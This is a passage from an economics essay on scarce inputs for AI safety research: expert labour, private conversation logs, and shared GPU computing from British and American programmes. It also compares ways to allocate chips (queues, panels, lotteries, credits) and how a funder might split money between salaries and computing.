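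Safety research needs biologists to write questions about dangerous knowledge, trained readers to label deceptive answers, and red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave. Like a GPU-hour, an hour of their time spent on one project is unavailable to any other.

Frontier developers buy the same expert labour to train and test their models. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for this work, reported in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. A safety test with 500 items that each take six hours to write and check would need 3,000 hours of work. At Mercor's average rate, that would cost about $255,000, or about a sixth of what the company paid out in a day.

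Safety researchers, then, are small buyers of common kinds of expertise, as they are of chips, and a group that can't afford programmers is short of money. Narrow specialists can themselves be scarce. Suppose that 50 people in the world understand a certain class of pathogen well enough to judge a model's answers, and each can spare 100 hours a year. Their combined 5,000 hours are enough for one 3,000-hour test but not two. If ten groups want such a test, higher pay will mostly decide which of them gets it, as it did for the physicists in Goolsbee's study.

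Experienced safety researchers are another small group of potential labellers. They are the best judges of whether a model's reasoning is subtly deceptive, but labelling takes time they could spend supervising newcomers.

Models can do some of the labelling, as in the audits by Chen and colleagues. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also used an automatic judge to count hidden rules. This saves many hours on routine cases, but someone still has to check the judge's decisions against human ones, especially when the judge comes from the same family as the model under test.

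### Records that developers keep

Some of the most useful data for safety research describes what models do outside experiments: customer conversations, incident reports, and training logs. Developers hold nearly all of it. Like model weights, this data is scarce because developers restrict access to it, and it doesn't become scarcer as the field grows.

A few large collections of conversations are public. LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models. WildChat (2024) contains a million conversations with ChatGPT, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access. Both are useful for studying what people ask and how models refuse, but their users chose a free research service, and their models are several generations old. Researchers can't use them to study how an agent behaves during several days of work inside a company. Data on training runs is also public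 for the Pythia models, including 154 saved versions of each model and the training data, so researchers can follow how a behaviour develops. No frontier developer has released anything comparable for its best model.

Trade secrets explain much of this scarcity, but privacy would limit releases even if a developer wanted to share its data. People can be identified from what they write even after their names are removed. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches within days. Chatbot logs could make people even easier to identify, because people tell chatbots far more than they typed into a search box.

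Developers could answer researchers' questions about the conversations without releasing them. Differential privacy, the technique behind the reusable holdout, makes this safer by adding noise to each answer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that changing any single record then barely changes the probability of any possible answer. But each answer still reveals a little, and the privacy losses add up. Suppose a developer's total limit on privacy loss allows one count with an average error of one. Under the simplest accounting, 100 counts within the same limit would have an average error of 100 each. If 50 conversations in a million show a model deceiving its user, an error of that size would hide them.

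Opening private records in this way would make them rival, since every researcher's questions would use up part of a shared limit. Publishing each answer would help, because researchers would not need to repeat questions that others had already asked.

### Shortages that grow with the field

Of all these shortages, wear on test sets and demand for specialists depend most directly on the number of researchers. The wear is cheap to offset. If submissions grow by 21 percent a year, in line with the field's long-run growth, a test of 500 items needs 105 new ones to keep the worst-case error constant. At six hours each and $85 an hour, they cost about $54,000, less than four months of a MATS technical fellow's maximum computing budget. Finding people who can write them is harder. A funder can hire writers for a programming test on the open market, but a test of rare biological knowledge or subtle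 deception needs 630 hours from a small group of specialists whose time other safety projects and the developers also want. Training more of these specialists takes years.

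## Adding shared computing power and dividing it up

Training a specialist takes years, but a government with enough money can add computing power much faster. The United States and Britain have done so since 2023, and companies and charities have started smaller schemes. How much these efforts relieve crowding depends on how many chips they provide, who gets them and in what quantities.

### Programmes that add supply

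The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives American researchers time on government and company computers. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The federal task force that designed NAIRR had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, so the award pays for an organisation more than for a large stock of chips.

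Britain has bought supercomputers for its AI Research Resource, which began with £250 million and two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, according to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the national research funder UKRI. Running nonstop, they would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. Dawn had 1,024 Intel GPUs, and Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine, replaced it in UKRI's scheme in October 2026. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the cost of all public computing until then at up to £2 billion.

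Neither country reserves a share for safety. NAIRR's 900 teams and educators work on every kind of AI. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered the largest awards to projects in materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and automated scientific discovery. Safety researchers can apply for much smaller awards through a general route, whose suggested topics include algorithms that resist attacks and explain their decisions. There are a few hundred technical safety researchers in the world, so their share of either programme is probably small.

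Other schemes serve only safety researchers. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lends outside researchers time on a GPU cluster. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, offers cloud computing along with its grants. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British universities $50 million of computing a year for five years, for research on the safety of autonomous agents. Koopman (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* that Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London will use it.

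At $2.60 an hour, $50 million pays for about 19 million GPU-hours, or 2,200 H100s running all year. That is about 40 percent of what Isambard-AI can supply, and it would be a very large addition for such a small field. But Nvidia pledged dollars, so the number of hours depends on the hourly price it sets. Nvidia had also not announced how the universities would split the computing when Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) appeared.

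An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Koopman that researchers who work mainly with one company's tools may design safety benchmarks that reflect those tools. The worry is reasonable, but Nvidia's promise adds little to this risk, because most academic clusters already run on Nvidia chips.

### What the UK evaluation found

London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the British programme for the government, which published the results in November 2026. According to Salmon's account of the results, researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects on Isambard-AI and Dawn. If all the projects had run at once and split the chips equally, each would have had about 16, four times what the typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could use. The actual shares differed because projects started and finished at different times and companies also used the machines.

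The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government project. In their survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report on Britain's public AI computing as a whole estimates a return of £6 for every £1 spent.

The survey probably makes the programme look better than it is, because it covered people who had gained access. People who were rejected or gave up on the forms might well have a lower opinion of it. Users also can't easily say what they would have done without the programme, and some would have rented chips or waited for a local cluster.

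The evaluation found that capacity was enough to meet demand during the period it covers, but that by the end of that period demand was starting to look "constrained by system capacity." The consultants link the change to new allocations, especially those for start-ups supported by Sovereign AI, a government venture fund. Isambard-AI formally launched only in July 2025, and people need time to hear about a machine and prepare a project for it, so some spare capacity was likely at first, whatever the long-run demand.

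Safety researchers share this shortage but did not cause it. For a national machine, the number of researchers in the growth formula has to include everyone who uses the machine. If safety researchers are 2 percent of the users and their number doubles, the total grows by 2 percent, too little for anyone to notice. If the number of other users doubles while the machine stays the same, each safety researcher's share falls by almost half. A safety-only cluster protects its users from growth in other fields but still leaves them exposed to growth in their own.

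### Whether new supply draws new demand

Road planners call it induced demand when a new lane fills with drivers who previously stayed home or took another route. The same can happen when a shared cluster expands. In the earlier example of an open cluster, 100 units of computing power attract 400 users and add nothing to what those users could produce elsewhere. If the owner doubles the computing power to 200 units, people join until there are 800 users. The cluster is then just as crowded as before, so the new chips also add nothing to what users could produce elsewhere.

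If the owner instead admits only one user per unit of computing, doubling the computing doubles the cluster's gain over what its users would have produced elsewhere, from 50 to 100. The value of an expansion can therefore depend almost entirely on how many users the owner admits.

Free entry has such an extreme effect here because the example assumes an endless supply of equally good users. A cluster for safety researchers alone would run out of such users fairly soon, but a national machine open to every science and every start-up might not. According to Salmon, the number of papers that refer to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities over the past five years, by more than 200 percent.

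Sovereign AI's scheme received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in its first three months, according to the fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 40 percent more than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The fund responded by doubling the computing power available to its start-ups. But the average request was for about 335,000 hours, enough to keep 38 chips busy all year, and a firm that pays nothing for the hours has an incentive to ask for more than it needs.

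In March 2026, Harvard's Kempner Institute announced an expansion that more than doubled its cluster, to 1,144 GPUs. In October its co-director, Bernardo Sabatini, still described demand around the university as "essentially infinite", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). He was arguing for a plan to buy about as many chips again. Demand for anything valuable and free looks infinite, so such remarks are weak evidence of how useful another thousand chips would be.

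New demand can also be the purpose of an expansion. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a team that has used 180,000 GPU-hours to build models from video of people's daily lives. Renting that time would cost about $470,000, so the project would probably not exist on this scale without Isambard-AI. If an expansion lets researchers revive projects they had shelved for lack of chips, it has worked even if the queue is no shorter.

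Expanding shared computing power achieves less when it attracts people who already had access to chips. *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that overstretched supercomputers in Australia have forced academics to use private facilities that may not suit their work. If Australia built more public capacity, some of these academics would return to it. They would save money and perhaps get more suitable machines, but much of their research would have happened anyway.

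### A forecast that implies millions of chips

The British government also commissioned a demand forecast from the consultancy Technopolis. According to Salmon, it estimated that British users currently need 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. The estimate of current need is almost certainly far too high if it describes real use.

Using 33 to 40 billion hours in a year would take 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running day and night. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's entire fleet had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At $2.60 an hour, British users would spend $86 to $104 billion a year. The forecast also attributes about 15 percent of demand met so far to national programmes, which would be 5 to 6 billion hours. Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply at most 57 million, roughly a hundredth of that. Other national machines can't make up the difference, because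 Isambard-AI is the most powerful of them.

The method may explain the size of the figure. DSIT (2025), then the science department, ordered a "bottom-up demand analysis", which adds up what users report. The questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, defined current use in terms of GPU requirements. According to Salmon, Technopolis cautions that the answers probably overrepresent people who already use national facilities. Extrapolating from their answers to the whole country would make the total much too large, and a mistake in the units could do the same.

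The growth rate might still be right despite an error of this kind, provided the error affects every year equally. If demand rises from 33–40 billion hours to 1.1 trillion in five years, it roughly doubles every year. A twentyfold expansion between 2025 and 2030 is growth of 82 percent a year. On those figures, even a government that kept its promise in full would fall slightly behind, but a forecast with such a doubtful starting point can't support much planning.

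### New chips and old ones

Adding up GPUs also hides differences between them. Bede, a cluster shared by universities in the north of England, has some nodes with Nvidia's Grace-Hopper chips, which are closely related to the H100, and others with V100s, which date from 2017. In August 2026, the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* reported that the Grace-Hopper nodes were oversubscribed while the V100 nodes had spare capacity, and urged researchers to use the V100 nodes.

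AI researchers can't simply move to the V100 nodes, partly because of memory. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes, while the newer Grace-Hopper chip has at least 96. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 60 gigabytes, so it fits on one Grace-Hopper chip but not on a single V100. Splitting it across several V100s is possible but slow and laborious. The V100 nodes also have an unusual type of main processor, so some software won't run until somebody rebuilds it.

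The V100s are still good for other work. Manchester recommends them for double-precision calculations, which physicists and chemists often need but AI researchers seldom do. They would also be suitable for some safety research. One V100 has enough memory to train a model with one billion parameters, which takes about 16 gigabytes plus some working memory.

Bede therefore has spare capacity overall but a queue for its Grace-Hopper chips. A funder who saw only the overall figure would conclude that users were not crowded, and one who saw only the queue might buy more chips than necessary. Converting to H100-equivalents wouldn't help, because that measure counts calculations and ignores memory. The pattern also fits de Meza and Gould's analysis of free access.

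### Sixty-four GPUs and eight teams

Dividing a stock of chips can reduce its value. Suppose eight teams share 64 H100s and each wants to train a 140-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 2,240 gigabytes for each model. That fills 28 H100s, and working memory brings the number to 32.

If the owner divides the 64 chips equally among the eight teams, each team gets eight chips with 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to start its experiment, so no team finishes in four weeks. If the owner instead lets two teams at a time use 32 chips each for a week, all eight teams finish in four weeks. Each team uses 5,376 GPU-hours, the same amount that eight chips provide in four weeks.

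Equal division works when a smaller share only slows the experiment down, as on the eight-GPU server, but not when the experiment has a minimum size. That minimum can come from memory, as here, or from a deadline. Researchers can sometimes lower the minimum by keeping part of the model in slower memory or training only a few of its parameters, but these methods take longer or change the experiment.

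The Kempner Institute's cluster, for example, normally limits each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. The user limit prevents a researcher from doing a single run that needs 32 GPUs, even when hundreds are free. It protects other people from long queues, but an owner can suspend it for a few days each month and still keep most of that protection. Sabatini expects a larger cluster would let researchers use a significant number of GPUs for months.

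An allowance in GPU-hours avoids the problem if the scheduler accepts large jobs. UKRI awards up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. With the maximum award, a team can run four or five chips continuously for that period, or 32 chips for 13 days. A team that has used 90 percent of its award may ask for 50 percent more. That would bring the maximum to 15,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 16,000 H100-hours that agents used in a week on the 72-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues studied.

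### Choosing among applicants

Taking turns works only if everyone can wait. Suppose now the 64 chips are available for one week, so only two of the eight teams can run their experiments. The experiments are worth 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but nobody knows this for certain beforehand.

| Rule | Average value of completed experiments |
|---|---|
| Eight chips for each team | 0 |
| First come, first served, if speed has nothing to do with merit | 9 |
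| Lottery among all eight | 9 |
| Experts identify the best four, then draw two by lot | 13 |
| Experts rank all eight correctly | 15 |
| Auction in which bids reflect merit | 15 |
| Auction in which bids reflect only wealth | 9 |

Any rule that lets two teams finish does better than equal shares. How those rules rank against each other depends on how much the people choosing can know about the teams. If experts can separate the better half from the worse half but can't rank teams within the better half, they achieve 13 whether they draw lots or argue for a week, and drawing lots is faster.

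**Queues with fair-share priority.** Many clusters run a queue in which recent heavy users move back. One common formula, in the scheduling program Slurm, gives each group a priority of

2^(−use/share)

where use is its recent fraction of the machine and share is its entitlement. A group that has run nothing has a priority of 1, one that has used exactly its share has 0.5, and one that has used twice its share has 0.25. Past use counts for less as time passes. Chips that one group leaves idle go to another, so capacity isn't wasted as it is under fixed reservations. But the formula contains nothing about the value of the work, and a group can't save up its share indefinitely for one big experiment.

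The owner also has to decide who should get equal shares, for example universities or individual researchers. After funding for Bede ran out in July 2026, six of its eight universities agreed to pay for another year. Each now has a sixth of the machine, up from an eighth. Manchester is the largest of them, so equal shares for universities probably mean a smaller share for each of its researchers.

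**Expert panels.** The British government appointed independent panels to assess applications for its science awards of 200,000 and one million GPU-hours. The panels judged ambition, credibility and fit with the priority areas, and required evidence that applicants had used GPUs before and could not progress without more. These criteria make sense for large awards, because a team that has never used a cluster could waste much of a million GPU-hours, which is a hundred times UKRI's small award.

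Panels favour people who are good at applying. The science call closed 30 days after it opened, and Allen and Taufer warn that short deadlines may favour institutions that already have teams, partners and administrative staff. ACCESS, another American programme for sharing computers, makes applying easier by approving small requests quickly and reviewing only large ones competitively. Even so, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 percent of users of such national resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. The average user there got only about a fifth more time than a user elsewhere. Computing time is therefore concentrated at these universities mostly because they have most of the users, and helping people at other universities to apply would spread it more than adjusting the size of awards.

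**Lotteries.** UKRI uses a lottery for part of its small awards. A staff member briefly reviews each application and places it in one of three tiers. Every two weeks, UKRI distributes the available hours, starting with the top tier. People in that tier who have never used the resource get priority, and UKRI draws lots for the rest if necessary. The middle tier may get any remaining hours, also by draw. Successful applicants can expect access about a month after they apply.

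This is close to the rule that achieves 13 in the table, and it takes little of reviewers' time. However, unsuccessful applicants have to apply again, so someone with a one-in-three chance needs three attempts on average. Researchers may also submit as many separate projects as they like, which gives large groups more chances of being selected.

Draws could also be used to measure how computing power affects research, though owners of clusters seem to have neglected this. Winners and losers in the same draw differ only by luck, so UKRI could follow both for two years and measure how much 10,000 GPU-hours add to a team's output, which the survey of users could not show. Measuring the effect on safety research would require enough safety projects in the draws, and losers who won a later draw would make the comparison less clear. It would still be the closest thing to the thought experiment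 of giving some laboratories more chips and watching what happens.

**Prices and tradable credits.** A price makes people weigh the value of their experiment against the delay it causes others, as Mendelson recommends. Charging real money favours rich groups, but an owner can instead give every team the same number of credits and let teams trade them. Suppose each of the eight teams receives enough credits every week for eight chips. A team that wants 32 chips can borrow credits from three others and repay them over the next three weeks. If all eight teams do this in turn, they reach the same timetable as before, and no administrator has to know what each experiment needs.

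Credits could also reduce the imbalance on Bede. Suppose an hour on a Grace-Hopper chip costs five credits and an hour on a V100 costs one. If a job takes one hour on the Grace-Hopper and three on the V100, the researcher will choose the V100, which costs three credits instead of five. If the same job takes ten hours on the V100, the researcher will choose the Grace-Hopper. Researchers know how fast their own programs run on each chip, and the prices give them a reason to choose accordingly.

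Trading works badly if teams hoard credits and spend them all before a conference deadline. Expiry dates limit hoarding, but they also encourage people to run experiments of little value before their credits expire. UKRI's three-month limit creates the same incentive, as does its rule that only those who have used 90 percent of an award can get more.

### Researchers or chips

A funder who has to decide between salaries and computing can use a simple rule. If the last dollar spent on chips adds more output than the last dollar spent on researchers, the funder should move money to chips, and it should stop when the two are equal. Let w be the yearly cost of a researcher and p the yearly cost of a chip. The best split satisfies

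marginal output of a researcher / w = marginal output of a chip / p

With Cobb-Douglas output, Y = R^a × K^(1−a), the marginal outputs are aY/R and (1−a)Y/K. Putting these into the condition gives

pK / wR = (1 − a) / a

So the funder should spend a fraction 1 − a of the budget on computing, whatever the prices.

Suppose that a researcher costs $150,000 a year and that an H100 rents for $2.60 an hour, or about $22,800 a year. Let a be 0.55, as in Greenblatt's model of capability research. A funder with $10 million has these options, among others:

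| Share spent on computing | Researchers | Chips | Output, compared with the best split | Value of the last dollar on chips, compared with the last dollar on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 44 | 67% | 7.4 |
| 30% | 47 | 132 | 95% | 1.9 |
| 45% | 37 | 198 | 100% | 1 |
| 60% | 27 | 263 | 95% | 0.5 |

The best split provides about 5.4 chips per researcher. A funder doesn't need to hit it exactly, because spending anywhere from 30 to 60 percent of the budget on computing loses at most about 5 percent of output. Spending only 10 percent loses a third of output, even though it funds the most researchers and so looks best in an annual report based on headcount.

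The right value of *a* depends on the work. For theory it is close to 1, and the funder should buy almost no chips. For experiments on large models it may be well below 0.55. So a funder with a mixed portfolio shouldn't apply one ratio to every group. It can give groups money to spend on either input and see what they choose.

The elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers (σ) also matters when chip prices change. If rental prices rise by 30 percent, the best number of chips per researcher falls by 12 percent when σ is 0.5, 23 percent when it is 1 and 41 percent when it is 2. Spending on computing relative to salaries should therefore rise by 14 percent, stay the same or fall by 23 percent, respectively. Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for safety research, so keeping the split between computing and salaries constant is a sensible compromise.

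The rule assumes that a funder can buy chips in small amounts, which seems not to hold when a project needs a minimum number of them. A team that needs 32 chips gains nothing from the first 31. Renting 32 for a year would cost about $729,000, which few teams could justify, but renting them for a week costs about $14,000. Renting and sharing replace a large fixed cost with a modest one, which gives small teams a strong reason to pool their computing even if none of them would otherwise have to queue.

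Pooling can also lower the price. Harvard's plan to spend roughly $25 million on about 1,100 GPUs works out to $22,700 each, almost exactly the cost of renting an H100 for a year. If the chips last four years, and electricity and staff cost as much again as the hardware, owning one costs about $11,400 a year, half the rental price. Buying is then cheaper if the chips would otherwise be rented more than half of the time. One small team can rarely keep a cluster that busy, but 20 teams might. Halving the price would let the funder in the table buy twice as many chips and raise output by 37 percent, far more than it could gain by adjusting a split that is already roughly right.

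Many programmes don't give users this choice. UKRI's awards and Nvidia's promise are for computing only. A team might have $300,000 for two salaries and free use of 50 chips, worth $1.14 million a year. An extra dollar for salaries would then add more than four times as much to its output as an extra dollar for chips. If the team received the $1.14 million in cash instead, it could hire about three more people, rent 28 chips and produce 32 percent more.

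Private funders can correct the imbalance by paying for what the computing programmes leave out. At 5.4 chips per researcher, the 2,200 H100s that Nvidia might provide under its promise would be enough for about 400 people, almost two thirds as many as are on the 2025 list of technical safety staff worldwide. The three universities are unlikely to have that many safety researchers soon. A charity that supports safety research there should probably spend its money on people, starting with those who can supervise others.
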